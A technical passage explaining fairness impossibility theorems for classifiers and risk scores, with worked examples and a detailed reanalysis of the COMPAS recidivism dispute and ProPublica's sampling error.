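Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, asked which combinations of seven common measures a yes-or-no system can satisfy for two groups. They count a combination as possible if the cells of the confusion matrices can still vary over some range, and if this is true for a whole range of unequal base rates. Combinations that work only with equal base rates, or only when some cell is zero, do not count. By this test all 21 pairs of measures are possible, but only 5 of the 35 sets of three, and no set of four. (Their "predictive equality" means equal false omission rates, not equal FPRs.)

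So a designer can equalize any two of PPV, NPV, FPR and FNR, but not three unless one kind of mistake disappears. Equalizing some pairs also has serious drawbacks. The next table gives an example, for groups A and B, of each pair that combines one predictive value with one error rate.

| Equal in both groups | Remaining error rate | Remaining predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| PPV 80%, FNR 20% | FPR: A 20%, B 5% | NPV: A 80%, B 95% |
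| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | FNR: A 80%, B 20% | NPV: A 54%, B 95% |
| NPV 95%, FPR 5% | FNR: A 5%, B 20% | PPV: A 95%, B 80% |
| NPV 80%, FNR 20% | FPR: A 20%, B 80% | PPV: A 80%, B 20% |

An organisation that used Tool 1 for group A and Tool 2 for group B would get equal PPV and equal FNR. The tools flag the same share of people with the property, and their flags are equally reliable, but the FPR is four times as high in A. That ratio equals the ratio of the groups' starting odds, regardless of the 80% and 20% chosen here, so it grows as the base rates move further apart. Garg and colleagues warn that the FPR gap may make this combination unsuitable for some uses.

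Requiring equal PPV and equal FPR, a natural compromise for someone worried about false accusations, severely limits the TPR in group A. It must be a quarter of the TPR in group B, which cannot exceed 100%, so the tool must miss at least 75% of the people in A who have the property, however accurate it could otherwise have been. Similarly, Chouldechova found that in the COMPAS data, matching the white defendants' PPV and FPR would have meant an FNR of about 70% for Black defendants.

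Equal NPV and equal FNR, which Garg and colleagues also list as compatible, can be even worse. In the last row of the table, the tool flags 80% of the people in group B who have the property and 80% of those who don't. Its PPV in group B is 20%, the same as the base rate, so the flag carries no information about anyone in that group. Different values would not make this combination useful, because the FPR in B is always at least 75%.

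Tool 1 satisfies one of Defrance and De Bie's five possible sets of three, because its FPR, FNR and overall accuracy are all equal across groups. Its accuracy is equal only because its FPR and FNR are both 20%. If the two rates differed, accuracy would depend on the base rate, the share of people with the property.

Two more sets add "treatment equality", an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, to a pair of criteria that already guarantees it. The pair is equal PPV and equal FNR in one set, and equal NPV and equal FPR in the other. In the table's first row, for instance, the tool misses 100 people and wrongly flags 100 in group A, and misses 40 and wrongly flags 40 in group B, so the ratio is 1 in both groups.

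Equal PPV, equal NPV and equal accuracy can also hold together. Defrance and De Bie solved this case numerically and noticed that all three can hold for some base rates but not for others. The reason follows from the formula for the flagged share. Accuracy is an average of PPV and NPV, weighted by the shares of people flagged and unflagged. Since those shares differ between the groups, accuracy is equal only if PPV equals NPV. If both are 90%, the base rates must lie between 10% and 90%.

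The remaining set combines equal FPR, equal FNR and an equal share of people flagged in each group, a condition known as demographic parity. The share flagged is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so with unequal base rates the shares can match only if TPR equals FPR. A system can therefore meet all three conditions, but only by flagging people with and without the outcome at the same rate, which makes its flags useless for predicting the outcome. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a counterpart for the data that goes into a prediction. When base rates differ, removing all information about group from the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that could help to predict the outcome. Demographic parity cannot hold alongside equal PPV and NPV either when base rates differ, because once PPV and NPV are fixed, the base rate determines the share flagged.

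### Human decisions and unequal base rates

These derivations apply to human decisions as well as to software, because they depend only on counts of people in four cells, and anyone who sorts people into two categories produces those counts. Pollanen makes this point about the limit on PPV. A caseworker who chooses by instinct which claims to investigate has a PPV and an FPR in each group, even if nobody has calculated them. Replacing a tool with a caseworker may change the size of the gaps, but it cannot eliminate both the gap in predictive values and the gaps in error rates while the base rates differ and the caseworker makes both kinds of mistake.

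The algebra is the same whatever causes the base rate, p, to differ between two groups. The cause may be poverty, the choices of each group's members, or the way officials collect the data. Chouldechova points out that criminal justice records contain only the reoffending that the authorities detect. According to the FBI figures she cites for 2015, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. An auditor working from the records would find that an imperfect tool could not satisfy both standards. If the auditor could see what people had done, the base rates would be equal and the conflict would not exist.

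Base rates can also change in response to the system. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly based on how the system is likely to classify them and what the consequences will be. The designer first equalizes TPR and FPR across groups by adding some randomness to the classifications, then adjusts the consequences, such as the size of a fine, until both groups comply at the same rate. When error rates and base rates are both equal, the groups' confusion matrices have the same proportions, so their predictive values are equal too.

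With this method, the same classification may carry different consequences in different groups. A tax agency, for example, might have to fine members of one group more than members of another for the same finding. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, which many people accept, but a fine that depended openly on race or sex would be much harder to defend. The method is also theoretical, and it works only where people can choose whether to have the property, so no fine or benefit could equalize the rates at which two groups of patients have tumours.

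## Does the conflict remain for risk scores?

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no labels, but COMPAS and many other systems give each person a score. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that the conflict remains for scores, even though a score can take many more values than a label.

They considered three conditions, the first of which is calibration within groups. The other two stand in for equal error rates, because a score has no error rates until someone chooses a cut-off. Balance for the negative class means that people who lack the property have the same average score in each group. Balance for the positive class means the same for people who have the property. If a system's only scores are 0 and 1, these averages are its FPR and TPR, so the two balance conditions become error-rate balance.

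According to their theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

### The proof

Let m be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who lack the property, and y the average score of those who have it. The average score of the whole group is then (1 − m)x + my.

Calibration determines what that average must be. If 100 people in a group score 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them have the property. The same is true at every other score, so the group's total score equals the number of people with the property, and its average score equals its base rate:

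m = (1 − m)x + my.

This rearranges to (1 − m)x = m(1 − y). In group A, where m is 50%, x = 1 − y. In group B, where m is 20%, x = (1 − y)/4. If x and y are the same in both groups, then 1 − y must equal a quarter of itself, so y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the property scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0, which is perfect prediction. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same result. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, and a system can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that score is useless.

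The calibrated version of Tool 2, with scores of 0.80 for a flag and 0.05 for no flag, has these averages.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks the property** | 0.23 | 0.0875 |
| **Has the property** | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| **Everyone** | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The averages in the bottom row match the base rates, as calibration requires. But among people without the property, the average score in group A is more than two and a half times the average in group B.

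The conflict also applies to the forged-document detector, even though it satisfied both predictive parity and error-rate balance, because calibration also covers the people it does not flag. To be calibrated, its score for them would have to be 0.33 in group A and 0.11 in group B. Fraudulent claimants would then have an average score of 0.67 in A and 0.56 in B.

The same pattern appears in real data. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained a simple model on the Florida records that ProPublica published and tested it on 30% of them. The average predicted risk was close to the observed reoffending rate for both African-American defendants (55.2% predicted, 54.1% observed) and other defendants (40.7% predicted, 39.9% observed). But among people who did not reoffend, the average prediction was 47.8% for African-American defendants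 and 36.2% for other defendants. Among people who did reoffend, the averages were 61.5% and 47.4%.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

A designer who cannot have all three conditions might keep calibration and settle for one of the balance conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this option, calling x the generalized false positive rate and 1 − y the generalized false negative rate. For a calibrated score, the equation above fixes the ratio between these rates, so a more accurate score lowers both and a less accurate one raises both. If nobody can improve the score for the group with the higher rate, the designer can equalize that rate only by making the other group's score less accurate.

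Their method does this by ignoring individual information for a randomly chosen share of the group with the lower rate and giving those people the group's base rate as their score. The score stays calibrated because the property is as common in a random sample of the group as in the whole group.

Take Tool 2's scores and suppose the designer wants equal generalized FNRs. They are 0.23 in group A and 0.35 in group B, so A's score has to get worse. Giving everyone in A a score of 0.50 would raise A's rate to 0.50. The designer needs to go only part of the way, and the share of people whose information the system must ignore is

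(0.35 − 0.23) / (0.50 − 0.23) = 44%.

So 44% of group A get a score of 0.50 whatever their records contain. This closes the gap in generalized FNR, but it also raises A's generalized FPR from 0.23 to 0.35. B's stays at 0.0875, so the gap in generalized FPR nearly doubles.

Equalizing the generalized FPRs instead is impossible in this example. B's rate would have to rise from 0.0875 to 0.23, but a calibrated score can raise it to at most 0.20, which happens when the system ignores all information about individuals in B and gives everyone a score of 0.20.

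Pleiss and colleagues found their own method troubling for two reasons. It creates equality only by harming one group, without making the score more accurate for the other. It also picks the people it harms at random, so two patients with identical records could get different risk estimates by chance. A cleverer algorithm might spread the harm more evenly within the group, but they proved that no calibrated method can equalize the same error rate with fewer errors unless someone finds a more accurate score for the group with more errors.

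"On Fairness and Calibration" tests the method on three datasets. When predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, the method equalized the generalized FNR for women and men, but the FPR gap widened and overall error rose. When predicting heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, it equalized a weighted sum in which a missed case counted three times as much as a false alarm. This raised error only slightly, mainly because the sums were already almost equal, and it did not equalize either kind of error separately. With COMPAS scores, equalizing the generalized FPR for Black and white defendants was impossible for the same reason as in groups A and B. The paper concludes that it may often be better to choose between calibration and equal error rates than to pursue a weak version of both, and that the most useful remedy is better data about the group with more errors.

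### Weaker forms of calibration

The proof uses calibration only to establish that each group's average score equals its base rate. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that a weaker condition is enough. This condition, base rate tracking, which Eva proposed in 2022, allows the average score to differ from the base rate as long as it differs by the same amount, in the same direction, in every group. Suppose the base rates of two groups are 2/3 and 1/3, and a system gives everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second a score of 1/2. Both scores are too high by 1/6, so the system satisfies base rate tracking without being calibrated.

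If d is the amount by which the average score exceeds the base rate, then m + d = (1 − m)x + my, which rearranges to

d = x − m(x + 1 − y).

If d, x and y are the same in both groups but m differs, the expression in brackets must be zero. Neither x nor 1 − y can be negative, so x is 0 and y is 1, and the score is again perfect. Stewart and colleagues report the same result when the ratio of average score to base rate, rather than the difference, must be equal across groups.

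McNamara had proved the theorem about differences five years earlier, under another name, with a formula that also shows what an imperfect score must do. If x and y are the same in both groups, then

gap in average scores = (y − x) × gap in base rates.

If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, Tool 1 has a y of 0.8 and an x of 0.2. It flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 18 percentage points, which is 60% of the 30-point gap in base rates. Any useful but imperfect score with balanced averages understates the difference between the groups' base rates. This can be a distortion or a welcome correction, depending partly on how far the recorded base rates can be trusted.

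Calibration can be weakened enough to avoid the conflict, but it then requires little. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called spanning, which requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. Spanning rules out a system that scores every member of a group above the group's base rate. But if being flagged counts as a score of 1 and not being flagged as 0, any tool that flags some but not all members of each group satisfies it. Tool 1 therefore satisfies spanning despite its unequal PPVs of 80% and 50%. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that spanning is weak on its own and propose it only as one of several requirements.

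### Equal error rates after a cut-off

Nielsen and Stewart also point out that writers use "equalized odds" for three different conditions on a score:

| What must be equal across groups, among people with the same true outcome | Relation to the other conditions |
|---|---|
| The average score | the balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues |
| The share of people above a chosen cut-off | neither implies nor follows from equal averages |
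| The share of people at every score | implies both of the others |

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores, but an organisation that makes decisions with a cut-off may care more about the share of people on each side of it. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed how a calibrated score can equalize that share across groups.

Tool 1, for example, has equal error rates. Replacing each person's label with the actual rate of the property among people in their group who received the same label turns the tool into a calibrated score.

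| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by Tool 1** | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Unflagged by Tool 1** | 0.20 | 0.06 |

In each group, each score equals the share of people with that score who have the property, so the scores are calibrated within groups. If a caseworker flags everyone in both groups with a score of at least 0.40, she flags the same people as Tool 1, and the FPR and FNR are 20% in each group. The average scores are still unbalanced, as the theorem requires. People with the property average 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which the tool flags everyone with the property in both groups, but their average scores are 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other.

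This works for a cut-off c if, in each group, the PPV is at least c and the false omission rate is below c. Flagged people can then have calibrated scores at or above c, and unflagged people can have calibrated scores below it. For Tool 1, c must be above group A's false omission rate of 20% and no higher than group B's PPV of 50%.

Whether a suitable tool exists depends on how well the available data predict the property. The hard case is a cut-off between the two base rates, because a score that carries no information would put all of one group above it and all of the other below. With a cut-off of 30% in groups A and B, the conditions that Reich and Vijaykumar derive require that, in both groups, the data allow a tool to do better than catching 76% of the people with the property while wrongly flagging 44% of those without it. Tool 1, which catches 80% and wrongly flags 20%, easily meets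 this requirement. Cut-offs above or below both base rates always allow a solution, but it may flag nobody or everybody.

Their algorithm starts from the most accurate score available and searches for the equal error rates that are least harmful to the decision-maker. It then changes some people's scores, partly at random, while keeping the scores calibrated and the changes as small as possible. Applied to COMPAS scores, it removed the racial gaps in error rates at ProPublica's "high risk" cut-off and preserved calibration. Pleiss and colleagues reported a failure with COMPAS, but they were trying to equalize average scores, so the two results are consistent.

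In a second test, Reich and Vijaykumar used US household survey data to model a hypothetical lender who approves only applicants with at least about a 90% chance of paying their bills. Using the most accurate score, the lender would have approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with higher education and 66.1% of those without it. The algorithm raised the lender's loss by about 3% and made the approval rate 72.7% for both groups, without requiring equal FPRs. Removing sensitive information from the data instead lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised the loss by 14%.

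Calling the score "calibrated" can obscure two limits of the result. The caseworker in the example above uses the same cut-off for both groups, but the score depends on group membership. People flagged by Tool 1 score 0.80 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Equal error rates also depend on the cut-off. An office that used 0.60 would flag nobody in group B and the same 500 people as before in A. Reich and Vijaykumar can keep error rates equal across a range of cut-offs, but only under stricter conditions and with a less accurate score.

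The PPVs are still 80% and 50%. Reich and Vijaykumar state that equal error rates leave the predictive values unequal. Their method reconciles equal error rates with calibration of the underlying score, but calibration is a weaker requirement than equal predictive values for the decisions people receive.

### Any two of three conditions

*The Pokémon Theorem* extends the result of Kleinberg and colleagues to a third criterion. Separation requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true outcome. Sufficiency requires the property to be equally common in both groups among people with the same score. The third criterion, independence, requires scores to have the same overall distribution in both groups. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of the three.

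Independence and sufficiency can never both hold when the groups' base rates differ. If the groups have the same distribution of scores, and each score goes with the same rate of the property in every group, the groups must have the same base rate.

Independence and separation can both hold only for a score that carries no information about the outcome. At every cut-off, both conditions can hold only if people with and without the property are equally likely to score above it, as with demographic parity and equal error rates for yes-or-no predictions. People with the property must therefore have the same distribution of scores as people without it.

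The proof for separation and sufficiency replaces each score with the actual rate of the property among the people who received it. This rate is the same in both groups by sufficiency, so the new score is calibrated. Its averages are also balanced, because of separation. The three-line proof above then shows that every new score must be 0 or 1. The original score must therefore perfectly distinguish people with the property from people without it, although its values may not match the actual rates. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in which everyone with the property scores 0.80 and everyone without it scores 0.75.

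### Can a list of criteria certify fairness?

Auditors usually check an algorithm against a list of criteria, each comparing an average between two groups, such as the share of people flagged or the average score. The paper's main theorem states that no finite list of this kind can certify that an algorithm is fair, even if the algorithm satisfies every criterion exactly.

A small example shows why. Suppose scores run from 1 to 4, with these distributions:

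| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| **Group B** | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

The average score is 2.5 in both groups, and half of each group scores at least 3. An auditor who checked only these two figures would find no difference. But 40% of group A and only 10% of group B have the top score, which matters if the top score means detention.

Some criterion can always detect such a difference. The auditor can give each score points equal to its share in A minus its share in B, here +0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.3. Group A then has a higher average than B, because the gap between the averages is the sum of the squares of these points. The auditor can add this criterion to the list, but each criterion imposes only one equation on the difference between the groups, and the requirement that each group's shares sum to 1 imposes one more. If the data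 can take more values than there are equations, another difference can satisfy them all. Three well-chosen criteria are enough to prove that the distributions are identical when there are four possible scores, but no finite number is enough when there are infinitely many possible values.

The theorem matters less for ordinary audits than its slogan suggests, because it equates certified fairness with identical distributions of data in the two groups. If men and women differ in height, a criterion about height will detect it, even if the algorithm never uses height and nobody would call the difference unfair. *The Pokémon Theorem* acknowledges that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. An auditor who cares about a few specific quantities can still check all of them. In the paper's experiments, a few criteria captured most of the measured difference between groups. With the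 best-chosen criteria, 10% of that difference remained uncaptured after 2 criteria on COMPAS data, 12 on one set of income data and 30 on another.

Predictive parity does not fit directly into this scheme, because PPV is a ratio of two averages, the share of the group that is correctly flagged divided by the share that is flagged. One solution is to put both averages on the list. If both match across groups, the PPVs match too, but this condition is stricter than predictive parity, which allows the groups to have different shares of flagged people.

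The other solution starts from the common PPV, v, and turns the ratio into a sum. Each correctly flagged person counts as 1 − v, each wrongly flagged person as −v, and everyone else as zero. A group's PPV equals v exactly when its total is zero. With v at 80%, Tool 2's total in group A is 480 × 0.2 − 120 × 0.8 = 0, and in group B it is 160 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.8 = 0. Tool 1's total is also zero in group A, but in group B it is 160 × 0.2 − 160 × 0.8 = −96. Writing this sum in terms of a group's base rate, TPR and FPR gives Chouldechova's identity again.

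## What did the COMPAS dispute show?

The argument over COMPAS applied both standards to real records, and several researchers have since recalculated the same rates from those records. COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to ProPublica, its main scores came from 137 questions that defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. Education and employment counted towards the score, but Northpointe (now Equivant) kept the calculation secret.

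In Broward County, Florida, every defendant assessed before trial received at least three scores from 1 to 10, for the risks of reoffending, violent reoffending and failing to appear in court. The dispute was mainly about the first of these scores. On each scale, 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

### ProPublica's count

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method behind the "Machine Bias" article. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

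The reporters counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. After they removed people with too little follow-up, 7,214 remained. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

| | Black: new arrest | Black: no new arrest | White: new arrest | White: no new arrest |
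|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| **Unflagged** | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who were arrested again, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. The charge of bias rested largely on these four percentages.

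Figures in the same table supported Northpointe's answer. The PPV was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). ProPublica published both percentages and noted that flagged Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than flagged white defendants.

COMPAS's separate score for violent crime had the same pattern and was much less reliable. Its false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and its positive predictive values were 21% and 17%. About four in five of the people it flagged had no arrest for a violent crime in the next two years.

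### The replies

William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied for Northpointe in 2016. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, notes that they used the complements of PPV and NPV, the shares of each label that turn out wrong. By ProPublica's counts, the label was wrong for 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants. Among defendants who were not flagged, it was wrong for 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which was similar for the two groups (64% and 67%).

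PPV was nearly equal for the two groups, and NPV differed somewhat more. Under either label, Black defendants were a little more likely than white defendants with the same label to have a new arrest. An official who read the labels identically for everyone would therefore have slightly underestimated Black defendants' chance of a new arrest.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, tested calibration on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files. These are the shares with a new arrest within two years:

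| COMPAS label | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They also predicted new arrests from age, sex and the ten-point score. Adding race to the model made no significant difference, and arrests rose with the score at the same rate in both groups. This is good evidence that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants. The evidence is weaker for violence, because 47% of Black defendants in the top band had a new arrest for a violent offence, compared with 38% of white defendants.

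Their objections to ProPublica's method are less convincing. They point out that Northpointe developed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, which used the scales on such defendants, but the error rates still describe how the scales performed there. They also object to merging "medium" and "high" into one flag, and recalculate the rates with only "high" flagged.

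| | White, flag at 5+ | Black, flag at 5+ | White, flag at 8+ | Black, flag at 8+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FPR** | 22% | 42% | 5% | 14% |
| **FNR** | 50% | 28% | 80% | 62% |
| **PPV** | 59% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| **NPV** | 71% | 65% | 65% | 56% |

Flores and colleagues thought this made a difference. False positive rates did fall for both groups, but the rate for Black defendants had been about twice the rate for white defendants and was now nearly three times as high. The gap in negative predictive value also widened, from 6 percentage points to 9.

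### Unequal error rates and unequal penalties

Chouldechova tested every possible cut-off on ProPublica's data, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. The base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The false positive and false negative rates differed between the two groups at every cut-off, including when the tool flagged only scores above 4 and the positive predictive values were close.

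With those base rates, her identity makes some gap unavoidable. If COMPAS's PPVs and FNRs had each been equal across the two groups, its FPR would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested (72%, against 52% of the white defendants).

She estimated that equalizing both PPV and FPR, with the PPV for Black defendants set at the white value of 0.591, would mean an FNR of about 70% for Black defendants. At that rate, COMPAS would correctly flag only about 600 of the 1,901 Black defendants in ProPublica's sample who had a new arrest, instead of 1,369.

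Differences in criminal history explain part of the FPR gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

How much the gap in false positive rates matters depends on the consequences of a flag. If a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average added penalty for people who would not reoffend differs between groups by that penalty times the gap. For example, if a flag added 12 months, then by ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 5.4 extra months and white defendants 2.8. Among people who would reoffend, the averages would be 8.6 and 6.3.

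Chouldechova also tried a rule under which the sentence rises steadily with the score, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants still received longer sentences on average, both among people who reoffended and among people who did not. There were too few cases in the most serious class of charge to tell whether this held there. If a flag led to treatment or support instead, Black defendants would receive more of the benefit because of the same gap.

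In practice, judges don't follow either rule. *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands* examined more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. Its use reduced confinement across demographic groups but widened the differences between racial groups. COMPAS remained in use after the controversy. Severson's (2026) draft report for a New Mexico jail, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, evaluates four years of its predictions.

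### The error in ProPublica's sample

For three years, researchers reused ProPublica's two-year dataset without noticing that it contained too many reoffenders. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed those people if they had no new arrest, but kept the 998 who had one. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found the mistake by plotting assessment dates. Removing the 998 cut the overall base rate from 45% to 36%.

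| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| **PPV** | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| **NPV** | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| **FPR** | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| **FNR** | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The FPR does not change, because it is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The FNR hardly changes, because COMPAS had flagged about the same share of the 998 (62%) as of the other reoffenders (63%). But the predictive values are calculated from people both with and without a new arrest, so they depend on how many of each the sample contains. Removing reoffenders takes out correct flags, which lowers the PPV, and missed cases, which raises the NPV.

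The mistake therefore affected Northpointe's evidence more than ProPublica's, although neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues caught it. Correcting it widens the gap in PPV from about 4 percentage points to 6. On a standard test for comparing two proportions, chance could just about explain the original gap but is unlikely to explain the corrected one. Chouldechova's conclusion holds, because when her calculation is repeated with the corrected figures, an equal PPV and an equal FPR would still require an FNR of about 70% for Black defendants.

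### Arrests are not offences

COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but every figure so far uses new arrests to measure it, and police leave many crimes unsolved. Some of the "false positives" in ProPublica's table probably did reoffend, and some of the people arrested may have been innocent.

If police missed a larger share of offenders in one group, the comparison between the groups could be badly wrong. As an extreme case, suppose that in the corrected data 18% of the white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended unnoticed, while no Black defendants had, and that COMPAS had flagged these hidden reoffenders as often as the white reoffenders whom police did arrest. Both groups would then have a base rate of 43%. For white defendants, the FPR would fall from 23% to 17% and the PPV would rise from 49% to 69%, compared with 55% for Black defendants. COMPAS would fail both standards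 even though the base rates were equal. Different assumptions about policing could shift the figures the other way, and which assumptions are right can't be determined from the Broward records.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, so no evidence establishes that Black people offend at a significantly higher rate. If arrests are a biased measure, a fairness rule that makes a tool worse at predicting arrests may not make it worse at predicting crime. Their argument is a good reason to distrust the base rates of 51% and 39%, but the same lack of data means nobody can show that the true rates are equal.

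Their further claim, that models like COMPAS amplify racial bias in their training data, is harder to accept as a finding about COMPAS. They describe the Broward records as its training data, but those records cover people whom COMPAS, already in use, scored in 2013 and 2014. Barenstein notes that the data Northpointe used to develop the score are not public. Without them, outsiders cannot distinguish bias that COMPAS learned from its training data from any that its design added.

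The score may also have influenced the outcomes used to judge it. Barenstein cites research by Bo Cowgill which found that judges sometimes used COMPAS scores in bail decisions, and that longer bail time affected whether defendants reoffended. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) looks for such influences by comparing how soon Black and white defendants with similar scores are rearrested. It follows 8,690 people for as long as the records allow, which avoids ProPublica's sampling mistake. But if two people with the same score have different arrest histories afterwards, the cause could be policing, conditions after release or their own conduct, and arrest dates alone can't show which.

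### What each side had right

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual verdict, that both sides were right because they measured different things. This is correct as arithmetic. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and the sampling mistake does not affect that result. Its flags were also about equally reliable for the two groups, though the gap was larger than Northpointe believed.

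Each side claimed more than its result supports. Given these base rates and PPVs, the error rates had to differ in some way, so the FPR gap alone does not show a fault in the score. Similar PPVs do not refute ProPublica's error rates, which Flores and colleagues reproduced in their own tables.

COMPAS also failed Northpointe's standard when men and women were compared, though this had little part in the dispute. Among people labelled high risk, ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women. That gap is more than twice the racial gap in PPV, even after Barenstein's correction. Northpointe offered a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

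## Can the conflict be reduced or avoided?

The proofs rule out exact equality, but few organisations would insist on it. If a flag were correct 80% of the time in one group and 78% of the time in another, most auditors would accept the difference. A system can also decline to classify some people, which changes who counts towards its rates. Where people choose whether to have the property being predicted, as taxpayers choose whether to file honestly, an institution may be able to bring the groups' base rates closer together.

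### How small is a small gap?

Suppose two groups have equal error rates and slightly different base rates. The flag's likelihood ratio is the same in both groups, so by the odds form the log odds of the PPV differ between the groups by exactly as much as the log odds of the base rate. A small change in a probability q changes its log odds by that change divided by q(1 − q), which gives

gap in PPV ≈ PPV(1 − PPV) / [p(1 − p)] × gap in base rates.

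| Base rate | PPV | Factor | PPV gap from a 2-point gap in base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.64 | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 50% | 1.6 | 3 points |
| 5% | 50% | 5.3 | 11 points |

The conflict is hard to reduce when the outcome is rare. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 19 in both groups has a PPV of 44% in a group with a base rate of 4%, and 55% in a group with a base rate of 6%. The base rates differ by only two percentage points, but the gap in PPV depends on their ratio, and 6% is 1.5 times 4%.

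When outcomes are rare, equalizing predictive values instead can still leave a large gap in error rates between groups with similar base rates. At a base rate of 5%, a tool with a TPR of 57% and an FPR of 3% has a PPV of 50% and an NPV of 97.7%. To keep both predictive values at those levels in groups with base rates of 4% and 6%, the tool would need TPRs of 45% and 65%.

The formula is accurate only for small gaps in base rates. Group A's figures for Tool 1 give a factor of 0.64. Multiplying this by the 30-point gap in base rates between A and B gives a PPV gap of 19 points, but the actual gap is 30 points.

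### The approximate theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their theorem about risk scores survives in an approximate form. Suppose a score meets calibration and both balance conditions to within a relative error of ε, so that an ε of 0.05 allows discrepancies of 5%. Let

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

A score that nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or the people who have the property receive an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups.

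The approximation can be loose because f shrinks slowly as ε falls. It is about 0.32 when ε is 5% and about 0.11 when ε is 1%. Groups A and B have base rates 30 points apart, so with a 5% tolerance the theorem as stated places no limit on them.

The inequality inside the proof is more informative. With base rates of 50% and 20%, it requires the average score y of people in group B who have the property to satisfy

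y ≥ [(1 − ε)² − (1 + ε)/4] / (3/4).

That is 0.97 for a tolerance of 1%, 0.85 for 5% and 0.45 for 20%. For these two groups, a 5% tolerance still requires a very good predictor, while a 20% tolerance requires much less. Much of the disagreement about whether the conflict matters in practice arises because writers have different tolerances in mind.

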